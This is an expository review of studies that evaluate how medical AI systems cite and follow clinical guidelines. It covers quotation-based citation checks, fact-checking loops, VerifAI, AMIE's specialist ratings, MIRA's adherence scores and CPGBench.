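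Durations can go wrong in the same way. To confirm hypertension with home readings, NICE recommends two sets of readings a day for at least four days and ideally seven. The guideline would not support a plan that asked for one reading a day for two weeks, although the plan would be on the right subject and might sound more thorough.

The strength of a recommendation is probably the easiest detail to miss. NICE recommends that doctors "consider" drug treatment for a person under 60 with stage 1 hypertension and a ten-year cardiovascular risk below 10%. A plan that says this patient "should start" a drug matches the guideline on patient and treatment but overstates how strongly it recommends the drug. A judge that looks for matching drugs and conditions could easily mark this as full support.

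An evaluator could split each action further, so that the drug, the dose, the timing and the strength each get a verdict. This shows the reader what is missing, but it also changes the score. If claim 2 in the plan scored by hand were split into "spironolactone is an option for him" and "the dose is 25 mg a day", the first would have full support and the second none. Citation recall would rise from 2 ÷ 5 to 3 ÷ 6, or from 40% to 50%, although the prescription and its source would be the same. An unsupported dose also counts the same as an unsupported follow-up date, so it would be better to report the two separately.

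The kind of source also matters. MedCite, VERICITE and BioGen all used abstracts of research papers. An abstract might report that spironolactone lowered blood pressure more than a placebo did in a trial. That would not entail that a doctor should prescribe the drug to a particular man, because the decision also depends on the harms, the alternatives and the results of other trials. A guideline panel weighs these before writing a recommendation, so a recommendation can support an action in a way that a single study usually cannot.

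A guideline's recommendation to consider spironolactone would not support a claim that the drug lowers blood pressure by a certain amount. For that claim, the plan would need to cite a trial or the evidence review behind the guideline. A plan that gives reasons for its actions may therefore need to cite guidelines for the actions and evidence for the reasons. Support rates measured on abstracts are at best a rough guide to how well an agent cites guidelines for actions.

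Contradictions also affect the plan in different ways. Studies often disagree, and a good answer may cite both sides. For example, the sample answer that Gupta and colleagues provide on enlarged tonsils and misaligned teeth cites studies that found a link and one that did not. But if a plan contradicts a recommendation that covers the patient, as AMIE's does on referral, the doctor needs to know why, and a list of supporting citations will not explain this.

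## Exact quotation and automatic correction of unsupported claims

To check AMIE's citations against NG136, a reader has to search a long guideline for the passage behind each action. A system can remove that search by printing the guideline's exact words next to each claim. Zhang and colleagues tested how well 14 language models quote the study's four American guidelines in this way, and how often the quotation is enough to confirm the claim.

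A third of the 222 questions ask for a fact in the guideline, a third describe a patient and ask what to do, and a third ask how to discuss a decision with a patient. A single search selected the guideline sections in advance, and every model received the same ones, so the differences between models come from how they wrote and quoted. The prompt asked for two or three short sentences, with a short quotation copied from the guideline after each claim.

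A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, picked out the sentences that made a checkable clinical claim. Each claim then had to pass three tests:

1. A citation has to follow the claim.
2. The quotation has to appear word for word in the cited section. A program checks this, ignoring differences in capitals, spacing and formatting and allowing an ellipsis in the middle.
3. The quotation has to establish every point of the claim. DeepSeek-V4-Flash judges this from the question, the claim and the quotation alone.

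The third test is stricter than most measures of citation support, because it gives no credit for evidence elsewhere in the cited section.

### What happened to Claude Opus 5's 658 claims

All 1,065 of Claude Opus 5's quotations passed the word-for-word check, but most of its claims contained something that was not in the quotation. GPT-5 mini, a smaller model, did best of the 14 models.

| | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5 mini |
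|---|---|---|
| Claims | 658 | 568 |
| With an exact quotation | 645 (98.0%) | 563 (99.1%) |
| Fully supported by the quotation | 244 (37.1%) | 445 (78.3%) |
| Missing evidence found later in the text the model had read | 316 | 82 |
| Fully supported once that evidence is added | 560 (85.1%) | 527 (92.8%) |

In nearly all of Opus's failures, the quoted text partially supported the claim. Of its 645 claims with an exact quotation, the quoted text gave no support to only two and contradicted none.

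Zhang and colleagues had DeepSeek-V4-Flash search the sections each model had read for the missing evidence. For 316 of Opus's claims, it found text covering the part of the claim that the quotation had left out. Including this text narrowed the gap between the two models from 41 percentage points to 8, so most of the gap came from how much evidence the models attached rather than whether they had any.

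The 85.1% figure is less certain than the 37.1% figure. A program confirmed that the recovered text was in the guideline, but only DeepSeek-V4-Flash judged whether the text established the claim. The team reports a human check of the support judge but not of this search.

After the search, 98 of Opus's claims still lacked full support. Of these, 54 overstated a point that the quotation did make, and more evidence of the same kind would not help. Another 29 contained details that the search could not find, 13 had no exact quotation, and 2 had a quotation that supported no part of the claim.

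Among the other models, GPT-5.4 reached 75.6% full support, Gemini 3.8 Flash 73.5% and Kimi K3 33.1%. Three lightweight models failed earlier in the process. Claude Haiku 4.5 miscopied nearly a third of its quotations and ended at 24.9% full support. GPT-4.1 mini ended at 13.2%, partly because it tended to put all its citations at the end of the answer, where a reader can't tell which claim each one belongs to.

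### Four ways to go beyond a quotation

Zhang and colleagues sorted the partly supported and unsupported claims into four types. Across all 14 models, there were 3,145 such claims:

| Type | What the model did | Claims |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported addition | Added a point that the quotation does not mention | 2,725 |
| Inflated strength | Turned "may consider" into "should", for example | 293 |
| Inflated scope | Applied advice for one group of patients to a wider group | 115 |
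| Association turned into cause | Presented a statistical link as cause and effect | 12 |

In one unsupported addition, Opus wrote that a pregnant woman should be counselled about taking 81 mg of aspirin a day, starting from 12 weeks, to reduce her risk of preeclampsia (a dangerous form of high blood pressure in pregnancy). The quotation covers the counselling, the dose and the purpose, but not when to start. A doctor who already knew about aspirin in pregnancy might want to check exactly that detail, and would have to open the guideline to do so.

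The overstatements are rarer but potentially more harmful, since they change how the advice applies. If a drug that "may be considered" in the guideline becomes one the patient "should" take in the plan, the doctor might press a hesitant patient for no good reason. Exact quotation helps because it puts the weaker wording beside the stronger claim, where an attentive reader can see the mismatch.

The split between the types depends on the judge. When the team used GPT-5 mini as the judge instead, the number of Opus's claims with inflated strength fell from 40 to 22, but unsupported additions remained by far the largest group.

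### Why the models' scores differ so much

Opus put more information into each sentence than GPT-5 mini did. Just over half of its quoted claims had at least 35 words, compared with 11% of GPT-5 mini's. Longer claims need more evidence, and Opus's quotations fully supported 59.3% of its claims under 25 words but only 28.1% of those with at least 35.

Claim length is only part of the explanation, because GPT-5 mini's rate stayed between 75% and 81% at every length. If Opus had kept its own success rate at each length but written the same mix of short and long claims as GPT-5 mini, about 51% of its quoted claims would have had full support, closing roughly a third of the gap.

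The prompt also lowered Opus's score. It asked for a "short" passage, and a model that follows this instruction may leave out the evidence for part of its claim. The team reran the test, this time asking for a passage that supports every point of the claim. Opus rose from 37.1% to 54.0% and GPT-5 mini from 78.3% to 88.6%, while quotations grew by about a quarter across all models. GPT-4.1 mini fell from 13.2% to 8.3% because it cited fewer of its claims and miscopied more of its quotations.

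Chance also had some effect. Opus scored 43.4% and 43.2% in two repeats with the original prompt, so the published 37.1% is the lowest of its three results.

The judge may also have been slightly too strict. Two of the researchers labelled 70 claim-quotation pairs without seeing its verdicts. They agreed with it on 91.4% and 88.6% of the pairs, about as often as they agreed with each other (91.4%). Whenever a researcher and the judge disagreed, the judge's verdict was less favourable to the claim, possibly because it was instructed to choose the less favourable verdict when unsure.

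Of the 30 pairs that the judge marked as partial support, one researcher rated four as full support and the other rated five. If the same proportion of Opus's partial verdicts were too harsh, its score would be about 45% to 47%. This is a rough estimate from a small sample.

Using other judges changed the scores but not the order of the two models. Grok 4.3 rated 29.6% of Opus's quoted claims and 65.9% of GPT-5 mini's as fully supported, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave full support ratings to 37.8% and 79.0%, respectively. The ranking is therefore more reliable than any single percentage.

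### Low support is not an error rate

The judge had to ignore everything outside the quotation, including its own medical knowledge, so a correct statement fails if its quotation is one clause too short. A score of 37.1% therefore does not mean that 62.9% of Opus's advice was wrong. For example, starting aspirin at around 12 weeks is ordinary obstetric advice, and the claim would presumably have passed if Opus had also quoted a sentence that gave the timing.

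When a quoted passage supports only part of a claim, a reader who wants to confirm the rest has to open the guideline, the work exact quotation is supposed to remove. A developer could reduce that work by searching for the missing evidence before the answer appears and adding what the search finds.

Zhang and colleagues point out that a claim can match its quotation perfectly even when the guideline is out of date, so advice with a high score could still be wrong. Their questions were also easier than real use, because a real patient's plan will include actions that no guideline in the library mentions.

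### Letting the model select but not write

A system can avoid errors from the model's own wording by answering only with quotations from the guideline. *SafeLLM* (Ive, Jozsa and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that answers clinical questions this way. The model first picks one guideline from a list of topics. A program then numbers the guideline's lines and gives them to the model with the question. The model replies with line numbers, such as 12–18, and the program prints those lines.

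Exact quotation prevents the model from inventing a dose or changing "consider" to "should". But it guarantees only that the wording matches the source, much as AMIE's decoding constraint guarantees only that the cited document exists. The model can still pick irrelevant lines, or pick a recommendation and leave out the line with its exceptions.

Ive and colleagues tested the system on short protocols for acute care from University College London Hospital (UCLH), longer guidelines from an NHS trust in Somerset, mostly about cancer, and full NICE guidelines. They measured what share of the words in a reference answer also appeared in the system's answer:

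| Guidelines | Questions | Average guideline length | Reference words found | Average answer length | Average reference length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCLH | 96 | 746 words | 94% | 109 words | 39 words |
| Somerset | 50 | 3,153 words | 57% | 147 words | 37 words |
| NICE | 500 | 5,224 words | 85–94% | 223–441 words | 28 words |

The two hospital results come from one model, GPT-OSS-120B, and the NICE range covers three others. The high figures need some caution because the UCLH reference answers were lines selected from the guideline, which suits a system that selects lines. In Somerset, clinicians wrote the reference answers in their own words, which probably explains part of the lower score.

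The NICE answers also became very long. GPT-5 mini found 94% of the reference words by printing 441 words on average, only about 15% of which matched the reference. A doctor would have to find the right recommendation among many others.

Three clinicians from the team judged the UCLH answers against the guidelines. They rated 95.8% as relevant or very relevant and found no major omissions. They rated 62.5% "just right" and 29% as containing unnecessary material. A version of the system designed to find the smallest safe set of sentences gave more focused answers, but 16.7% had a major omission.

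The prompts explain much of this difference. The line-selection prompt instructed the model to include a line whenever it was unsure, so the system avoided omissions by giving the reader more to read. For advice about a sick patient on a ward, including too much seems better than leaving something out. The ratings are less precise than they look because all three clinicians rated only 12 questions in common. They agreed unanimously on relevance for just three of those, though their disagreements were between neighbouring grades.

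### What selection gives up when a patient has several conditions

The system chooses only one guideline per question. Ive and colleagues argue that this suits acute hospital care, where a question usually concerns one main problem even if the patient has several diseases. For example, staff treat a dangerously high potassium level in much the same way whatever else is wrong with the patient. If another disease changes the treatment, the guideline usually has a section on it.

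That reasoning is sound for a question such as "Which blood tests are essential on admission?" but much weaker for a management plan. The invented 67-year-old woman with new atrial fibrillation, type 2 diabetes and reduced kidney function needs advice from at least two guidelines, and the system would have to leave one out.

Running the system once per condition would not fully solve this, because it would produce several lists of correct quotations with nothing to reconcile them. One guideline might recommend a drug that another advises against at her level of kidney function, and the system cannot state which advice should prevail. It also cannot turn a recommendation for a low dose into a prescription. Someone has to do that work, and a doctor might want help with it more than with any other part of planning.

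Adding even a few connecting words to exact quotations brings back the risk of error. *KR Labs at ArchEHR-QA 2025* (Kovács, Schmitt and Recski, 2025) describes a system that answers questions about patients' hospital records. A model writes a template, and a program fills it with sentences copied from the record. In one published answer, the template introduces the copied sentences as reasons for an emergency operation on a ruptured artery. One of them describes how well the wound was healing, which was not a reason for the operation, so the template made an accurately copied sentence misleading.

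Kovács and colleagues also had to keep each answer within 75 words. When the copied sentences were too long, the system summarised them, so some answers were no longer verbatim. A doctor reading a plan for several conditions would also want it shortened, and a model that summarises can change a dose or drop an exception.

### Atomic fact-checking

Another approach is to let the model write freely, then check and correct its answer. Vladika, Domres and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking*, built a loop that does this with cancer guidelines. An atomic fact is the smallest statement that makes sense and can be checked by itself. The loop has five steps:

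1. The model retrieves seven guideline passages and answers the question.
2. It splits the answer into atomic facts, typically about seven.
3. For each fact, it retrieves seven passages and marks the fact as true or false.
4. It rewrites each false fact and checks it again, up to three times.
5. It rewrites the whole answer using the corrected facts.

The question also counts as evidence in step 3. Otherwise the model might mark a patient's age as false because no guideline mentions that patient.

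For example, if an answer applied NICE's clinic blood pressure target to home readings and the search found the right passage, the model should mark the target as false and replace it with the one for home readings, which would change the advice itself. This depends on a new search for each fact. Vladika and colleagues found that searching again worked better than reusing the passages from step 1.

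They tested the loop on 215 questions, using GPT-4o for every step. Medical raters compared each answer before and after correction:

| Questions | Number | Answers improved | Answers made worse | False facts caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate cancer, also used to develop the system | 50 | 20% | 8% | 78% |
| Prostate and breast cancer | 60 | 10% | 0% | 47% |
| Real cases from a tumour board | 40 | 50% | 7.5% | 46% |
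| Neurology | 65 | 7.7% | 3% | 52% |

In total, about 41 answers improved and 9 got worse. The tumour board cases, which came from meetings where specialists decide on a cancer patient's treatment, had the largest gain and are the closest to management plans. Vladika and colleagues suggest that answers to the other questions had less to correct, because most of those questions had a direct answer in a guideline.

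The evidence for that gain is weaker than for the smaller gain on the 60 prostate and breast cancer questions. Four blinded physicians rated those 60 independently, and a fifth settled ties. One medically trained scientist, supervised by the doctor who had written the system's prompts, rated the tumour board cases.

Outside the questions used for development, the loop missed about half of the false facts, so an answer that has been through it may still contain errors. The 80% detection rate for hallucinations in the paper's abstract comes from another model, MedGemma 27B, on the 50 development questions. With GPT-4o, the rate was 50% on those questions and between 0% and 38% on the other sets. These percentages are based on very few cases, since hallucinations made up at most 2% of the facts in any set.

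The whole process uses about ten times as many tokens as writing the first answer, which makes it slower and more expensive. That may matter little for one difficult cancer case, but it would matter more for a clinic that wanted a plan at every visit.

Vladika and colleagues also compared their loop with self-refine, a simpler method in which a model criticises its own answer and rewrites it. They used AMEGA, a set of 20 patient cases with marking criteria based on guidelines:

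| Model | First answer | After atomic fact-checking | After self-refine |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 25.4 | 26.5 | 28.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 19.3 | 20.5 | 20.0 |
| MedGemma 27B | 21.8 | 24.2 | 22.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 20.2 | 24.6 | 21.0 |

Fact-checking helped the smallest model most. For Gemini, the difference between fact-checking and self-refine was not significant. GPT-4o did better with self-refine, possibly because general criticism can prompt a model to add missing advice, while fact-checking examines only what is already in the answer. However, self-refine does not link the corrected statements to guideline passages, so it does not make them easier for the reader to verify.

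In a more recent study, *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), the model answers from memory, and the system retrieves text from four European cardiology guidelines only afterwards, to check the claims. The retrieved text therefore cannot be the reason the model made a claim that passes the check unchanged. The same is true of citations that a tool adds to a finished plan.

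### VerifAI marks claims without rewriting them

A checker can also leave the answer unchanged and warn the reader. *VerifAI* (Košprdić, Ljajić and colleagues, 2026) describes a search engine for biomedical questions that works this way. It searches about 25.5 million PubMed abstracts and gives the best ten to a small model, which the team trained to cite a PubMed ID after each claim. A classifier then checks whether the cited abstract supports each claim, contradicts it or has no evidence on it.

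The reader sees supported sentences in green and contradicted ones in red. Pointing at a sentence brings up the closest sentence from the cited abstract, so the reader can overrule the classifier. The system doesn't send anything back to the writing model for correction.

In a test on 122 expert-labeled pairs of scientific claims and abstracts, the classifier was right 89% of the time, compared with 80% to 81% for three versions of GPT-4. Its accuracy was only 52% on health claims from another collection, most of them about COVID-19. A developer would need to test it on guidelines before using it with them.

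Košprdić and colleagues then ran the full system on 178 questions from BioASQ. The classifier agreed with labels from GPT-4 and GPT-4o on 81% to 84% of the claims. No experts labelled these claims, so the figures measure only agreement between models, which may make the same mistakes.

The classifier was least reliable on contradictions. GPT-4 or GPT-4o agreed with only 8% to 19% of its "contradicted" labels, which suggests that most red text would be a false alarm. In the test with expert labels, the classifier caught 21 of 27 contradictions but marked four of the other six as supported. Showing a contradicted claim in green is the worst outcome because it discourages the reader from checking the source.

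One of the claims the classifier misjudged was that the most common side effects of semaglutide, a drug for diabetes and obesity, are cardiovascular. The abstract listed stomach and bowel problems as the most common but did not explicitly state that heart problems were less common, and the classifier found no evidence for or against the claim. Guidelines contradict many claims by implication in the same way. For example, a guideline that recommends one drug as first choice conflicts with a plan that starts with another, even if it never mentions the other drug.

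VerifAI's verifier does not change the answers, so it has no before-and-after gain comparable to that of atomic fact-checking. The measured improvement in citations came from training the model that writes the answers. Over 908 test answers, this training reduced the number of invented PubMed IDs from 26 to 3 and the share of answers without any reference from 18.2% to 0.6%. The verifier makes the wait longer because its classifier runs once for every claim.

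Well-supported sentences don't guarantee a good answer. According to GPT-4 Turbo, VerifAI's answers reached the same conclusion as the expert answer for 70.8% of the questions when it used its own search results, and for 81.5% when it used abstracts that experts had chosen. If the search misses important papers, a reader could therefore see an answer in green that reaches the wrong conclusion even though every sentence matches its abstract.

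MedRAGChecker, by Ji and colleagues, also detects errors without repairing them. They recommend using it only for screening, with a person overseeing any important decision. That seems right for VerifAI too. Doctors can use its colours to decide which sentences to check first, but the colours are too unreliable to justify skipping any.

### Better advice or a better reference

A correction can raise a citation score without making the plan safer for the patient. For example, a plan to start spironolactone at 25 mg a day might cite a NICE recommendation to "consider" a low dose. A program could also cite another source that gives the 25 mg dose, soften "start" to "consider", or detect that the patient's potassium is too high for the recommendation to apply and remove the drug. Each change could improve the support score, but only removing the drug would protect the patient from a harmful prescription.

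The search for missing evidence in the quotation study makes only the first kind of change. It helps when the advice was right but the quotation was too short, which seems to have been the usual case in that study. It does not correct a wrong action, and may make one more convincing by finding a passage that appears to support it.

Vladika and colleagues report that atomic fact-checking often corrected wrong drug doses and also fixed answers that had confused one treatment with another. But their raters recorded only whether the whole answer had become better, worse or neither. An answer could improve because the treatment changed or because a background statement became more accurate, so the 50% gain on tumour board cases does not measure how many treatment decisions were corrected.

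The loop can also make correct advice wrong. In the tumour board cases, it occasionally marked true facts as false, and its rewrites made 17% of those facts wrong. An outdated guideline in the library could cause the same harm more systematically, because the loop would change up-to-date advice to match it.

Any method that checks one claim at a time will miss some errors, including omissions such as the genetic testing that AMIE's plan for Gurmeet left out. It can also miss the error in the plan that gives lisinopril to a woman with previous angioedema, because "ACE inhibitors are recommended for her kidney disease" and "her tongue swelled after taking enalapril" could each pass as true, and the danger appears only when someone reads them together.

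Forcing every claim into "true" or "false" also causes problems. In *Decide less, communicate more*, Joseph, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied how clinical experts verify medical claims from social media. Many claims were too vague to match with a clinical trial, and the verdicts were partly subjective. They recommend treating fact-checking as a conversation with the user instead of a process that reaches a verdict by itself. For a management plan, the program could ask the doctor whether "start spironolactone" is a firm instruction or an option to discuss, then check the version the doctor meant.

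When no one is available to answer questions, it may be safer to leave a gap in support visible. If Opus's aspirin advice appears with a quotation that doesn't include the starting date, a careful doctor can see that the date still needs checking. If a program then attaches a loosely related passage about 12 weeks of pregnancy, the date in the advice doesn't change, but the doctor loses the reason to look it up.

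## Whether the cited guideline fits the patient and the plan follows it

The checks described so far compare a reference with a catalogue record, or a claim with a passage, and none of them requires the patient's record. But guideline panels write each recommendation for a particular group of people, and a plan can quote a recommendation exactly while applying it to someone outside that group.

### One recommendation and five patients

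For a bladder infection in a woman aged 16 or over who is not pregnant, NICE's options include the antibiotic nitrofurantoin, 100 mg twice a day for three days, provided her eGFR is at least 45. Suppose an agent prescribes exactly that and cites the recommendation. The citation has full support whoever the patient is, but the advice fits only the first of these five:

| Patient | Covered? | What should change |
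|---|---|---|
| Woman of 30, healthy kidneys | Yes | Nothing |
| Woman of 30, 20 weeks pregnant | No | Seven days instead of three |
| Woman of 78, eGFR 32 | No | Usually a different antibiotic |
| Girl of 8 | No | A dose based on her weight |
| Man of 30 | No | Seven days instead of three |

To judge whether the guideline fits the patient, a checker needs the patient's age, sex, pregnancy status and latest kidney test, as well as the part of the guideline that sets the conditions. If the search returned only the line with the dose, even a checker with the full record could miss a mismatch. If the guideline depends on pregnancy and the record does not show whether a woman is pregnant, the checker should answer "cannot tell".

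Checking is harder when a patient has two conditions, because two guidelines may both apply and disagree. For a man with painful osteoarthritis and heart failure, osteoarthritis guidelines commonly allow a short course of anti-inflammatory tablets, while heart failure guidelines warn against them because they make the body retain salt and water. If a plan cites only the osteoarthritis guideline, the citation applies to him and supports the prescription, but the drug could still put him in hospital.

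A doctor is sometimes right not to follow a guideline that fits the patient. Suppose an 84-year-old woman has blood pressure above her target but has fallen twice since her last dose increase. Her doctor may reasonably leave the dose alone, yet a plan that raises it and cites the target would look better referenced than the doctor's.

### What specialists made of AMIE's references

Palepu and colleagues asked specialists to judge separately whether AMIE's advice cited guidelines and whether it followed the guidelines. The study included 21 primary care physicians and 21 patient actors in Canada and India, and 100 invented cases, 20 from each of five specialties. Each case ran over three visits by text chat. An actor played every case twice, once with AMIE and once with a physician, in random order and without knowing which was which.

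AMIE and the physicians had the same library of 627 documents. After each visit, both filled in a form with their diagnoses, their plan and the guidelines they selected as most applicable. Specialists in the relevant field then rated the forms and transcripts without knowing which were AMIE's.

In the preprint, one specialist rated each case. At the first visit, 98% of AMIE's cases got a good rating for backing treatments with an explicit guideline reference, compared with 86% of the physicians' cases. For aligning treatments with the guidelines, the figures were 89% and 75%. These are shares of cases, not of individual treatments. The specialists used a four-point scale for references and a five-point scale for alignment, and the team counted the top two grades on each as good.

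During peer review at *Nature*, Palepu and colleagues collected ratings from three specialists per case and took the median. The revised results, with AMIE's figure first and the physicians' second, were:

| Cases with a good rating | Visit 1 | Visit 2 | Visit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatments carry an explicit guideline reference | 100% / 92% | 100% / 91% | 100% / 86% |
| Treatments align with the guidelines | 91% / 78% | 93% / 75% | 97% / 79% |
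| Plan recommends appropriate treatments | 87% / 66% | 90% / 62% | 94% / 71% |
| Applicable guidelines selected | 91% / 87% | 92% / 94% | 91% / 92% |
| No conflict with a guideline, or a justified one | 88% / 81% | 86% / 82% | 85% / 83% |

The first two rows show that a reference is a poor sign that a plan follows the guideline. All of AMIE's cases had good ratings for references, including the nine first-visit cases without good alignment. At least 14 of the physicians' cases also had references but lacked good alignment. The form required everyone to name at least one document from NICE and one from BMJ Best Practice, which probably raised the reference ratings.

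Plans that followed the guidelines did not always recommend good treatment either. At the first visit, 13 of AMIE's plans did not get a good rating for recommending appropriate treatments, but only nine fell short on alignment with guidelines. So at least four plans followed the guidelines in what they recommended but were still clinically inadequate in the specialists' view, perhaps because they left something out.

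The fourth row comes closest to measuring applicability. When one specialist rated each case, AMIE had a significant lead in selecting applicable guidelines at the first visit, 92% to 76%. In the second round of rating, with three specialists per case, that lead shrank to four percentage points and was no longer significant. AMIE kept its advantage in following guidelines in that round.

### Cases written from the guidelines

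These results come from cases that suited the test, because each had a definite diagnosis and an applicable guideline that a good search could always find. The writers based each case on one NICE document and one BMJ document, both in the library, and wrote a reference plan for each visit that was consistent with the two documents.

Some patients in real clinics do not fit any guideline well. For them, a careful agent would omit the citation or warn that the closest recommendation is for a different group. AMIE's study could not show whether AMIE would do this, because the cases gave it little reason to. Many cases involved several diseases or patients who withheld information, but the main ratings pool these with simpler cases, so they do not show how AMIE handled conflicting guidelines.

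The choice of guidelines also put the physicians at a disadvantage. One of the *Nature* referees asked whether it was fair to judge doctors from Canada and India against British guidance. Palepu and colleagues acknowledged that the physicians may not have been familiar with it, but replied that the physicians had unlimited time to read the library after each consultation. Even so, a Canadian doctor who treated a patient well by Canadian standards could have lost marks for alignment. AMIE had never practised under another country's standards, and it processed about six full documents for every plan.

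Another referee doubted the physicians' performance more generally. In one of the two cases the team shared in full, the physician settled on rheumatoid arthritis without asking further questions, and the referee did not think a real doctor would do that. Palepu and colleagues answered that physicians vary in practice too, and that they had chosen both cases to show weaknesses as well as strengths. They later agreed to release all 120 scenarios, including the 20 from development, so others can check how typical that consultation was.

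### Counting justified departures

The last row of the ratings table is meant to handle cases like the 84-year-old who keeps falling. AMIE and the physicians were asked on the form whether they had intentionally departed from a guideline they had selected and, if so, why. The example reasons given were that the guideline does not cover the situation, or that the patient or clinician prefers something else. The specialists could then accept the departure as justified.

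AMIE and the physicians did not differ significantly on this measure at any visit. In 12% to 15% of AMIE's cases, the specialists saw a conflict with a guideline that they did not consider justified. A plan could earn one of the top two grades for aligned treatments and still conflict with a guideline elsewhere, for example in its follow-up, which may be why this rate seems high beside the alignment ratings.

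The measure gives the same mark to a plan that has no conflict with the guideline and a plan that explains its conflict well, so a reader cannot tell whether AMIE ever departed from a guideline for a good reason or followed the guidelines nearly every time. Palepu and colleagues note that experienced clinicians depart from guidelines more often than novices do, so an agent that never departs from them may be behaving like a novice.

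Evaluations would be more informative if they reported one of four outcomes for each action: the plan followed the applicable recommendation, departed from it with a sound reason, departed from it without one, or addressed something that no recommendation covers. A good plan for the man with osteoarthritis and heart failure would depart from a recommendation with a sound reason. It would cite the osteoarthritis guideline for the tablets he might otherwise have had, cite the heart failure guideline for the reason to avoid them, and state which advice it follows. If it cited only one guideline, the doctor would not see the decision they most need to check.

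### Scoring adherence without citations

An evaluator can check whether a plan follows a guideline even if the plan has no citations. *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* (Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues, 2026) describes MIRA, an agent that works inside a simulated hospital record system. MIRA questions a patient, orders tests, prescribes drugs, schedules operations and decides whether to admit the patient. A second language model plays the patient and answers from a real patient's documented history. MIRA has no guideline search and produces a set of orders instead of a cited plan.

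The 574 cases come from MIMIC-IV, a database of real American hospital records. The supplement to *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* lists 148 patients with appendicitis, 129 with an inflamed gallbladder (cholecystitis), 90 with a blood clot in the lung (pulmonary embolism), 54 with diverticulitis and 52 with pancreatitis. The other 101 had urinary tract infections, pneumonia or pancreatic cancer.

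To score adherence, the team set criteria for each condition in advance from the relevant guideline, such as whether a patient with pancreatitis should receive intravenous fluids. An automated judge then compared each patient's prescriptions with the criteria, drug by drug. The same procedure works for doctors, who rarely cite anything when they write orders. It can also find omissions, as the referee did in AMIE's pheochromocytoma plan.

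Two groups of physicians treated 311 of the cases in the same system. One group had four board-certified physicians, and the other had four residents and two board-certified physicians. On average, MIRA's adherence was 35 percentage points higher than the first group's and 36 points higher than the second's.

The results varied by condition and type of drug. In pancreatitis, MIRA was significantly more likely than either group to prescribe fluids. It also followed the advice on pain relief more consistently in most conditions. It fully followed the advice on antibiotics only in pneumonia, the condition with the second-fewest cases, and some patients with other infections received treatment that departed from the guidelines.

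Guideline adherence does not measure whether the diagnosis is correct. MIRA correctly diagnosed only 72.4% of the pneumonia cases, its lowest rate for any condition, compared with 98.6% of the appendicitis cases. In a real emergency department, nobody would give the agent the right guideline, so if it mistook pneumonia for another condition, it could fully adhere to a guideline that does not fit the patient.

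Some of the 35-point gap may come from the simulation. The board-certified physicians ordered only 28.3% of the blood tests that the real patients had received, while MIRA ordered 51.1%. This suggests the physicians entered fewer orders of every kind than they would at work. A doctor treating pancreatitis would normally give fluids, but may not have thought to type the order into a research tool. Ferber and colleagues do not report a direct test of this.

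The scoring method also cannot easily account for good reasons to depart from the guideline. If a patient with pancreatitis also had severe heart failure, a doctor might deliberately give less fluid. That plan would lose marks under a fixed criterion for pancreatitis unless the criterion included an exception for heart failure.

### Recorded care and patient safety as other yardsticks

Ferber and colleagues also compared the procedures MIRA requested with those the hospital had performed. MIRA requested all 124 of the keyhole appendix operations in the records. In the cases that both MIRA and the board-certified physicians treated, across the eight conditions, MIRA requested 53.5% of the recorded procedures and the physicians requested 38.3%.

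This measures agreement with past practice, not adherence to guidelines. According to the team's supplement, the records show one of several valid ways to reach a diagnosis, and some choices depended on the available equipment or on unrecorded details. An agent could match the records by repeating a habit that guidelines advise against, or differ from the records by following newer advice.

A separate safety check comes closer to testing whether the treatment fits the patient. A board-certified physician reviewed MIRA's output for 56 patients in six areas, including allergies, dangerous drug combinations and doses for patients with poor kidney function. The reviewer found no drugs that conflicted with a patient's allergies, no doses unsuited to a patient's kidney function and no serious drug interactions. Three patients had duplicate or overlapping prescriptions, which the reviewer considered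 clinically reasonable but not clearly explained.

With no errors of a given kind among 56 patients, the true rate could still be as high as about 5%. The reviewer also rated a prescription "likely safe" when the record contained nothing against it. This rule is sensible for a review, but a reviewer using it would miss dangers that are not in the record, such as an old allergy in another hospital's notes.

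The same review found a wrong dose in 11 of 468 prescriptions and a wrong route, such as by mouth instead of into a vein, in 15. All of these would meet a criterion that requires only that the patient received the recommended drug.

In another experiment, a modified version of MIRA decided whether 80 patients with pneumonia or pulmonary embolism needed admission. Doctors often use simple risk scores for this. The team gave MIRA the clinical data but not the scores, and did not tell it to use them. It admitted every patient who needed to stay. Of those who could have gone home, it also admitted 3 of 22 with pneumonia and 6 of 20 with pulmonary embolism. These nine decisions were overly cautious, but an adherence score would count them simply as failures.

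### Recognising a recommendation and following it

MIRA's adherence results cover eight common conditions. Tan and colleagues built a much broader test, CPGBench, from 32,155 recommendations in 3,418 guidelines. For each recommendation, they had a language model write a conversation between a patient and a clinician who applies it. They used the conversation in two ways.

One guideline recommends that a person who has had weight-loss surgery and is planning a pregnancy should contact the surgical unit for individual advice on folic acid and other nutrients. In the recognition task, the model under test reads a whole conversation, including the clinician's advice, and has to identify the recommendation and name the guideline it comes from. In the adherence task, the conversation stops just before the clinician gives the advice, and the model writes the next reply with no further instructions.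 An automated judge marks the reply as adherent if it contains the recommendation.

Eight models took both tests. The last column covers 6,632 recommendations that Tan and colleagues classed as safety-critical, meaning that an omission, delay or mistake could cause severe harm or death within hours or days.

| Model | Recommendation recognised | Guideline title named | Recommendation followed | Followed, safety-critical only |
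|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79.5% | 29.7% | 63.2% | 61.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.6% | 13.2% | 50.0% | 48.7% |
| Baichuan-M2-32B | 71.1% | 4.8% | 49.3% | 47.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 84.8% | 8.0% | 45.9% | 44.3% |
| GPT-4o | 82.7% | 7.9% | 41.8% | 39.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 72.0% | 4.2% | 37.3% | 32.9% |
| Huatuo-o1-7B | 77.3% | 3.6% | 29.5% | 25.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 79.4% | 5.3% | 21.8% | 16.7% |

Llama 3 8B recognised recommendations as often as GPT-5 but followed them only about a third as often. Recognition is therefore a poor guide to what a model will advise. Every model also followed the safety-critical recommendations slightly less often than the full set, although it recognised them more often.

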